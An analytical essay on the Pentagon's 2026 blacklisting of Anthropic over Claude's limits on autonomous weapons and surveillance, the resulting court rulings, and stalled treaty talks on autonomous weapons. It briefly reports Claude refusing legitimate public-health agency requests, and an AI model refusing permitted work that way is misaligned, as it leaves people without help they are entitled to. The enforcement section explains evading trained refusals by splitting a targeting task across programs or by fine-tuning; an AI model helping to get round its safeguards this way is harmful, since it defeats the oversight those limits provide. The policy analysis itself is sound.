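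In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must drop every restriction before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to the whole industry. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

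Such a clause limits the Pentagon only by law and by whatever policy it sets for itself. American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass the reviews in Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon could have put Claude in one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also worried that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an analyst may lawfully read one person's public posts, but software could read everybody's and build a file on each person. Better models might remove the objection about reliability, but they would probably strengthen the one about surveillance.

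### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by another Anthropic executive, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

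Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late that night (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

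On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. Anthropic received the designation letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law.

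### What Judge Lin decided

Lin, who sits in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on 26 March. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching to another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in a 59-page order, with four main findings:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.
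- **Due process.** Officials gave Anthropic no notice of the case against it and no chance to reply before they acted.
- **The definition of a risk.** The law in her case, Section 3252, covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not doing that. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work.
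- **The boycott.** Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as the government's own lawyers conceded.

She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and ruled for some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry it out.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could probably have let the contract end without losing in her court. She did not say that it must accept a seller's conditions. She also did not decide whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or acceptable, or whether Claude is good enough to control one.

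The government also narrowed its technical argument during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. At a hearing in July, its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it does hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

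### Why a second court ruled for the Pentagon

Lin's ruling left the other designation in place, and the Pentagon continued to replace Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 11 September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one.

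The two courts applied different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. That law doesn't require an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, but it rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, which she had accepted against the parallel designation.

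Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to be a reposted ABC News report.

The majority has a point about motive, because soldiers whose program refuses an order during an attack are in the same trouble whether its maker was malicious or principled. But its reading of "manipulate" is extremely broad, since every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The main protection for other suppliers is that the Pentagon must first find a significant national-security risk, but judges are reluctant to second-guess such findings. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to "a single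 private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

This court decided that the Pentagon had the authority and enough evidence to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. It didn't rule on autonomous weapons either, and its decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Hegseth summed up the ruling in a post as "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", without mentioning that another court had struck down the parallel label a month earlier.

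On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have answered yet. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

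### What other companies accepted

OpenAI published part of its agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not use them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is much weaker than Anthropic's similar-sounding exception because it forbids only what some other rule already forbids, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the restriction would arguably weaken too, unless other parts of the contract fix the older standard.

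OpenAI put more weight on how it would supply the models. It said it would run them only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and have security-cleared staff involved. A model in the cloud can't guide a drone whose radio link is jammed, but it could still choose targets before launch or send instructions while the link works. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival and had just won the business.

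Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work a few days before the deadline. Google's terms are less clear. If officials have followed Hegseth's memo, every new AI contract should by now include similar wording, but the Pentagon hasn't published the contracts, so outsiders can't check what else they contain.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is that in a democracy, voters choose the president and Congress to make the laws and answer for wars, and nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The institute says it filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.

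The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said the company's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval. Lin described this as an offer to make exceptions, and found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. It could be both an offer and a veto, since a company that can grant an exception can also refuse it.

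Anthropic can answer that setting a limit the customer knows about before buying is different from interfering in a battle. The limits had been in its terms for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company high security clearances and praised its work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many. A seller's refusal is a veto over military policy only when the customer has no substitute. This answer would be weaker if one company had a model far better than the rest, or if all the leading companies adopted the same limits.

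Companies can also choose limits that their current admirers would dislike. Someone who is glad that Anthropic refuses to support autonomous weapons might object if another supplier refused to help shoot down missiles aimed at a city. But an "any lawful use" clause gives voters less control than it seems to. Much of what restrains the American military here is policy that officials can rewrite without a vote in Congress, and Hegseth imposed the clause itself by memo.

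The disagreement about reliability is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic knows how its models fail, while the Pentagon knows the missions and tests each model before use. Neither has published results showing how often Claude would attack the wrong target. Anthropic's exception covers every lethal autonomous use, including narrow tasks that future tests might show the model can do reliably. Amodei said Anthropic based its proposals on Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which suggests that better test results could change the company's position on weapons.

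Michael has since described the restrictions as wider than two exceptions. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He concluded that a company whose terms stop weapons makers from using its software is a risk to a supply chain full of weapons makers. His description of the terms doesn't match Lin's account of the negotiations, in which only the two exceptions remained. Michael may have meant the stricter terms for ordinary commercial customers, who include some contractors.

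One can agree with the government about who should decide and still object to the punishment. In October, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties filed a brief against the ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them describing the process as "conclusion first and justification later". They also warned that developers will build fewer safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also supported it in a personal capacity.

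The cost to Anthropic so far is uncertain. It told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about working with it. But Claude overtook ChatGPT in app downloads for the first time, and in November the company went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small supplier that depended on military contracts might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

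### Are the two exceptions too narrow?

Other critics think Anthropic forbade too little. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare leaves the Pentagon free to use Claude in decision-support systems. By several accounts, Claude played some part in targeting during the war with Iran, and Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

Anthropic's own reasoning makes this harder to defend. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target alone, its proposals are only as safe as the human checks on them. Anthropic could have required the Pentagon to give reviewers a minimum time for each target, let them see the original images, or report how often they reject a proposal. The terms described in Lin's order include no such requirements.

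The two uses still differ, because a reviewer has a chance to stop an error. Detailed rules for reviewers would also involve Anthropic much more in running military operations, which is what the government accuses it of wanting. Whether people find the exception adequate depends largely on how much they trust the reviewers.

The other exception protects only Americans. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, so they might also permit the same analysis of a whole foreign city's messages. Anthropic can say that spying on foreigners is an ordinary job of intelligence agencies and that the law treats citizens differently, but this is unlikely to reassure people in that city.

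### What can a company enforce?

When customers use Claude over the internet, Anthropic can watch for forbidden uses, block some of them and close accounts. It can do very little of this on the Pentagon's systems, where it can't see the prompts or how the Pentagon uses the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the restrictions on Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, as "a purely contractual limit".

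| Measure | On the company's own computers | On an isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can look for breaches | The terms still bind the customer, but the company can't see breaches |
| Trained refusals | Work imperfectly, and the company can repair them | Still work imperfectly, but repairs require a new model |
| Monitoring and filters | Can block a request as it arrives | Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read |
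| New versions | The company can replace the model when it likes | The customer tests each version and decides when to install it |
| Cutting off access | Possible at once | Impossible for an installed model, though the company can withhold the next one |

Trained refusals are the restriction most likely to keep working on an isolated network, because they are part of the model itself. But they can also block requests that should be allowed. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The agency had a legitimate reason to ask, but the model had no good way to verify this.

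A military user could easily get round a refusal by splitting the task between programs. Suppose one program asks Claude to sort a list of vehicles by how closely each resembles a missile launcher, and a second sends a drone to the vehicle at the top of the list. Together the programs make an autonomous weapon, but Claude has only sorted a list. The company would need to see the whole system to know how the list was being used. A customer that can fine-tune the model may also be able to remove its refusals.

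Withholding the next model gives the company some leverage, since an installed model can't be updated like ordinary software and gradually falls behind its rivals. But the company can punish a breach this way only if it hears about it, most likely from a whistleblower or a journalist. Withholding the model also won't deter a customer that is already leaving.

If Anthropic relies only on a contract, it has to trust the Pentagon to keep to the terms, because it can't detect a breach. The Pentagon has to trust Anthropic if the model is trained to refuse some uses, since those might include something soldiers will need. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such training riskier for suppliers, because restrictions trained into a model can now count as manipulating it, even if the company has announced them.

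An independent inspector with a security clearance could ease the first problem by checking the usage records and reporting only whether the customer had kept to the terms. The inspector would also need access to the software around the model, because the drone in the example would look like a sorting job in the usage records alone.

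## Why have states not agreed on a treaty?

Anthropic's terms bind only its customers and Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, but a treaty could bind every government that joined it. Most governments say they want new rules on autonomous weapons, but after 12 years of talks in Geneva the major military powers have accepted only a nonbinding text.

### The two-tier proposal

Most proposed treaties have two tiers. The first bans some autonomous weapons, and the second regulates the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long an army may use them. In September 2026 Spain's delegate said that all delegations had come to welcome this structure, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Cuba's delegate complained at the same meeting that the text delegations had just agreed on didn't reflect it.

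This disagreement is possible because the first tier can be as narrow as a ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which are already illegal. The ICRC would add weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2022) also wants to ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control.

A government that accepted the narrow version could keep a drone that hunts infantry if its lawyers could identify a lawful use for it, but the ICRC's version would require the government to give the drone up. A government's support for "a two-tier approach" is therefore weak evidence of which weapons it would agree to give up.

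### From guiding principles to a consensus report

Stop Killer Robots reported that in 2018 a majority of states in the Geneva talks wanted a binding instrument and many others wanted a political declaration, but the expert group could agree only to keep discussing options. A year later the parties to the CCW endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people can't transfer accountability to machines. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives the history of these early meetings.

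The next Review Conference, in 2021, produced no negotiations either. Human Rights Watch blamed four weaknesses of the CCW: its members have no common purpose, decide by consensus, set no deadlines and sometimes threaten to exclude others from the talks. In 2023 the members did set a deadline, giving the GGE until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a mere declaration, so governments that disagreed about which they wanted could all accept the task.

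The deadline seems to have helped. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a single draft, the "rolling text". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised it after each round. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

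On the afternoon of 4 September 2026, the last day, the chair proposed that the group "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight while officially remaining on the same date. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Consensus means only that nobody present objected, though news reports said that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey, for example, stated for the record that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

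### What the final report left out

The table compares the December 2025 draft with the final report. The last column is based on what delegates and the ICRC said about the report the week after, and on Human Rights Watch's account.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | People can't transfer it to machines | Kept |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
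| Bias | States should take measures against it | Kept |
| Weapons nobody could use lawfully | Prohibited | Kept, but Brazil calls the language on prohibitions diluted |
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Prohibited | Gone |
| Changes to the mission | The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters by itself | Gone, according to France and Norway |
| Legal review | Before use, and again after significant modifications | The second review is gone |
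| Ethical considerations | Commanders should give them due regard | Gone |
| Design and development | The rules apply to these as well as to use | Gone |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Not in these words, though users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects | Gone, after appearing in the June 2026 draft |

Brazil's delegate said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version, but the December draft from the GGE on LAWS doesn't use these words. The governments that removed them in September were therefore partly undoing additions from a few months before. Losing the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects is more serious, because it had been in the draft since at least December and is supposed to restate existing law.

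Two changes are less clear. Human Rights Watch says the text now requires compliance only with IHL, not all international law, but the chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be somewhat broader. Turkey mentioned limits on mission parameters when it interpreted one paragraph a few hours before adoption, so some wording on those limits may have survived.

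Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria's delegate said only that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate said the group had run out of time to agree on subjects such as reviews of modified weapons. Lack of time may explain what happened to some technical paragraphs, but it doesn't explain the removal of a reference to ethics.

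The ICRC called the report "a missed opportunity" because it mostly restates general principles instead of giving weapon developers and soldiers specific guidance. The ICRC was still pleased that the report affirmed human responsibility, although the 2019 guiding principles had already done so. The agreed characterisation of an autonomous weapon is a bigger advance on those principles, because a treaty must specify which weapons it covers.

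### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. All UN members can vote, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. In the committee, 164 states supported the first resolution in 2023, 161 the second in 2024, and 156 the third in 2025, a total Stop Killer Robots also reports. In October 2026 the number was 163, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

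Support therefore hardly changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. In the first, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In the second, it arranged consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at these consultations, in May 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC repeated their call for a binding treaty by 2026. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations", and in its 2026 resolution it called on states to negotiate an instrument.

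A vote for one of these resolutions commits a government to very little, and fewer governments have gone further. By September 2026, 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments that wanted a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Human Rights Watch (2023) had already counted at least 90.

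### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds Review Conferences only every five years, so campaigners treated this one as a rare chance. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

Disputes over procedure took up much of the week, as they have before in the CCW. The members' annual meeting in 2025 was scheduled for three days but ended after 31 minutes without a general debate, Reaching Critical Will reported. In September 2026 Russia said the committee on new weapons should take up additional subjects only if everyone agreed beforehand, and rejected a discussion of explosive weapons in populated areas. In November *The Straits Times* reported that Russia had caused a "procedural impasse" at the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief,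 said afterwards that procedural disagreements had prevented any review of how well members apply the convention.

States had to decide how long the work on autonomous weapons should continue. In September, the United States had said the work would "almost certainly" need several years, and it proposed five. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed on two years. The expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

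"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate", the word campaigners wanted, but in UN usage it can mean drafting a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. Unlike the Geneva group, though, that committee knew it was writing a treaty.

Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are reasonable. The group now has to produce an instrument and not just a list of elements, but a government that wants no treaty can still block one in 2028.

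### Where the main governments stand

News reports differ on some governments' positions, probably because diplomats word their statements carefully. The table shows what ten governments asked for in September 2026. Some may have changed their positions by November.

| Government | Next step it wanted | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A new mandate for discussions | Sees no need for new restrictions |
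| Turkey | Further talks within the CCW, by consensus | Opposed |
| United States | Several years, more sessions and expert subgroups | Did not ask for them |
| India | More time for discussion, including of national practice | Did not ask for them |
| Israel | Further discussion | Did not ask for them |
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate" | Wants rules to develop, without saying whether they should bind |
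| France | A mandate that could be for negotiations | Left open |
| Germany | More work on "a meaningful instrument" | Left open |
| Britain | A mandate that builds on the report | Left open |
| Brazil | A clear mandate to negotiate | Wants a binding protocol |

France, Germany and China are the easiest to misread because they neither opposed nor demanded a treaty in these statements. France's delegate said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but he recognised that others might disagree and offered to accept whatever could win consensus. Germany's delegate wanted an instrument but didn't use the word "negotiations" or say whether the instrument should be binding. China's delegate mentioned "consensus-based negotiations", but these were to be about the mandate, not a treaty.

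### Military interest and the consensus rule

The simplest explanation for the deadlock is that powerful armies want these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate. Russia's delegate said in September that autonomous weapons had big advantages, including for complying with the laws of war.

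The CCW's history fits this explanation. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, which few armies relied on. A year later they only tightened the restrictions on anti-personnel mines, which many armies used. But military interest doesn't fully explain states' positions, since France and Britain also have large arms industries and neither has ruled out a binding instrument. Their armies may expect to keep the weapons they care about most, such as missile defences, under any treaty the two countries are likely to accept.

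Some governments oppose a treaty because of their military interests, and the consensus rule lets a few of them block everyone else. Changing the rule might not be enough, however. Many treaty conferences can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Two-thirds of the CCW's parties would be 86, and only 70 (55%) openly support negotiations. Supporters might still win if enough of the others abstained, because abstentions usually don't count, but the treaty would begin without much of the membership.

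The consensus rule can also help states that want strong limits, because it lets them block a weak agreement. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China backed a CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions. About 50 governments rejected it because a stricter treaty already existed and they thought the protocol would make these weapons acceptable again. In 2028 Brazil or Austria might have to decide whether to block a weak agreement on autonomous weapons.

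Most states support a treaty and could leave the CCW to write one elsewhere, so the consensus rule doesn't explain why they stay. Most haven't tried because they want the major military powers to take part. South Africa, for example, asked for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks to another forum. The deadlock therefore persists because several powerful governments don't want to be bound and most of the others don't yet want to go ahead without them.

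### Is the disagreement really about law?

Russia says it opposes new rules because existing law is enough. If all the objectors believed this, they should have had little trouble agreeing to write the existing law down. Yet the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit was dropped from the text, although the draft described it as something international humanitarian law already requires.

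Governments can have honest reasons to object to a restatement of existing law, because it may change the law slightly or apply it to a state it did not bind before. Neither Turkey nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains most of the rules on attacks. Turkey's delegate said that the word "must" in the report binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Without this statement, others might later cite the report as proof that Turkey had accepted rules it never ratified.

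Governments therefore disagree partly about the law and partly about how firmly they want to commit themselves. The American proposal to spend several more years clarifying how existing law applies could narrow their disagreement, but it would also delay any new restriction until those years were over.

### Could anyone check?

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that finds its own target may differ only in software from one that needs a pilot to mark the target. Armies are unlikely to let inspectors examine the software, and even an inspector who did so couldn't rule out a later update. Turkey insisted that nothing in the September report requires governments to share source code or training data.

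One way to verify a treaty is to check records of attacks instead of the weapons. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013. For every attack, the army would store a record of what the operator saw and the command the operator gave. It would then compute a short code, called a hash, from the record and give only the code to an international body. If investigators later asked about a particular attack, the army would hand over the record, and they would compute the code again to see if it matched. Even a tiny change to the record would produce a different code, so the army couldn't alter it afterwards without being detected.

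Investigators wouldn't need to check every attack. If a share *q* of attacks had no human approval and they examined *n* attacks at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be about

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 5% of attacks are violations, examining 50 records would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one. The chance falls to 39% if only 1% are violations.

The calculation assumes that the records are honest and complete. A hash proves that nobody changed a file after it was sealed, but not that the file was true, and an army could cheat by not recording its illegal attacks. Investigators would have to compare the records with videos, wreckage and witness accounts. A drone that has lost its link to jamming also can't send back a record of its last minutes, though the army could still store proof that a pilot had marked a target before the link failed.

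How difficult a treaty is to verify depends heavily on the rule it sets. A ban on possessing any drone capable of choosing its own target would require inspectors to examine software. If the treaty banned only attacking people with such drones, states could keep them, and verification would rely on investigations after suspicious attacks. That is weaker protection against a surprise attack, but investigators already do similar work on other suspected war crimes. A requirement that a weapon deactivate itself after a certain time is even easier to verify, since a buyer or an invited inspector can test it.

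The proposals now under discussion in Geneva are more modest. The December draft asked each government to investigate its own incidents. The United States and India want governments to share information about their practice voluntarily. Such exchanges could build some trust, but nobody could use them to catch a government that lied.

Still, verification doesn't seem to have caused the deadlock. None of the Russian, American, Indian or Israeli statements in September gave it as a reason for avoiding a treaty. Governments joined the CCW's existing protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention even though none of them has inspectors. Verification is likely to matter more if talks become serious, particularly between rivals who fear that the other side will cheat and win a war before anyone notices.

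### Three ways around the deadlock

Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties (65) can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and every state may attend, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Seventy parties already say they support negotiations, which would be enough if at least 65 of them backed calling a conference. Panama suggested exploring this route in September, citing an options paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore.

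But a government may support negotiations and still be unwilling to force them on the United States. Article 8 also says that such a conference may agree on a protocol "with the full participation of all States represented". Opponents would probably interpret this as another consensus rule, so the conference could begin with an argument about how to vote.

Governments frustrated with the CCW have twice negotiated a weapons treaty outside it. In October 1996 Canada invited other states to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines within about a year, and they finished the text in September 1997. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties.

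A treaty can be negotiated faster if only the governments that want it need to take part. Landmines were banned this way, but they were easier to ban than autonomous weapons. Everyone knew what a landmine was, armies could count and destroy their stockpiles, and survivors could describe what mines had done to them. A setting in a drone's software is much harder to destroy, and there are few, if any, verified victims of a drone that chose its own target.

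The General Assembly can start negotiations or adopt a finished treaty by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty seven years later, so a major power that stays out at first may join later.

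If negotiations moved to the UN General Assembly, the 67 of its 193 members that are outside the CCW could take part. A treaty written there could also cover police and border guards, whereas the CCW is about armed conflict. Russia says that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, and India doesn't want a parallel set of rules. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty quickly because its supporters already had a complete text. The Geneva group has only a list of elements, so the Assembly would have to write most of a treaty first. If the group completes a text by 2028 and a few governments block it, the Assembly could start from that text instead.

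### What declarations can do

Some governments have chosen promises that aren't legally binding. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states endorsed. They promised, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, test their systems and train the people who use them. The declaration doesn't ban any weapons, and neither Russia nor China endorsed it.

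A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same year. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a document at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China declined.

Governments can agree on declarations quickly, and these declarations cover software that proposes targets, which the Geneva talks leave out. A declaration could have encouraged the United States or Israel to publish how often reviewers reject the software's proposals. But a new government can drop its predecessor's promise without breaking any law, and support for the REAIM documents fell as armies began to use this software on a much larger scale.

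### A treaty without the main producers

Singapore's delegate called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said one without the states that have significant capabilities could "hardly be considered effective". The delegate is right if the treaty is meant to control what happens between Russia and Ukraine or around Taiwan. Such a treaty wouldn't stop Russian drones, and Ukraine is very unlikely to give up a weapon that Russia keeps.

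Such a treaty could still affect the market. Turkey and Israel sell drones to many countries, and a company would need a compliant version to sell to the treaty's members. Members could also refuse to export components for banned weapons, though most drone parts have civilian uses and are easy to buy elsewhere. Armies that fight alongside members would have to agree on which weapons they could use in joint operations.

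Human Rights Watch expects a treaty to also influence states that do not join it, by stigmatising the weapons. The ban on anti-personnel landmines offers some evidence for this. The United States never joined the ban, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. States that did join have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

The same treaty shows how stigma can weaken under threat. The United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Such countries would face similar pressure under a treaty on autonomous weapons, and might not join at all if it banned drones that search for tanks. A ban limited to weapons that target people would restrict them less, and would cover the weapons that soldiers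 and civilians have most reason to fear. But a country that expected an infantry invasion might still refuse to join.

If supporters of a treaty leave Geneva and write a strong one elsewhere, the major military powers may stop negotiating and treat the subject as closed. But while supporters wait for consensus, armies will keep buying these weapons, and each purchase gives another government a reason to oppose a ban. The two-year mandate postpones this choice until 2028, but supporters could use the time to prepare a complete treaty text to take to the General Assembly if the expert group fails.
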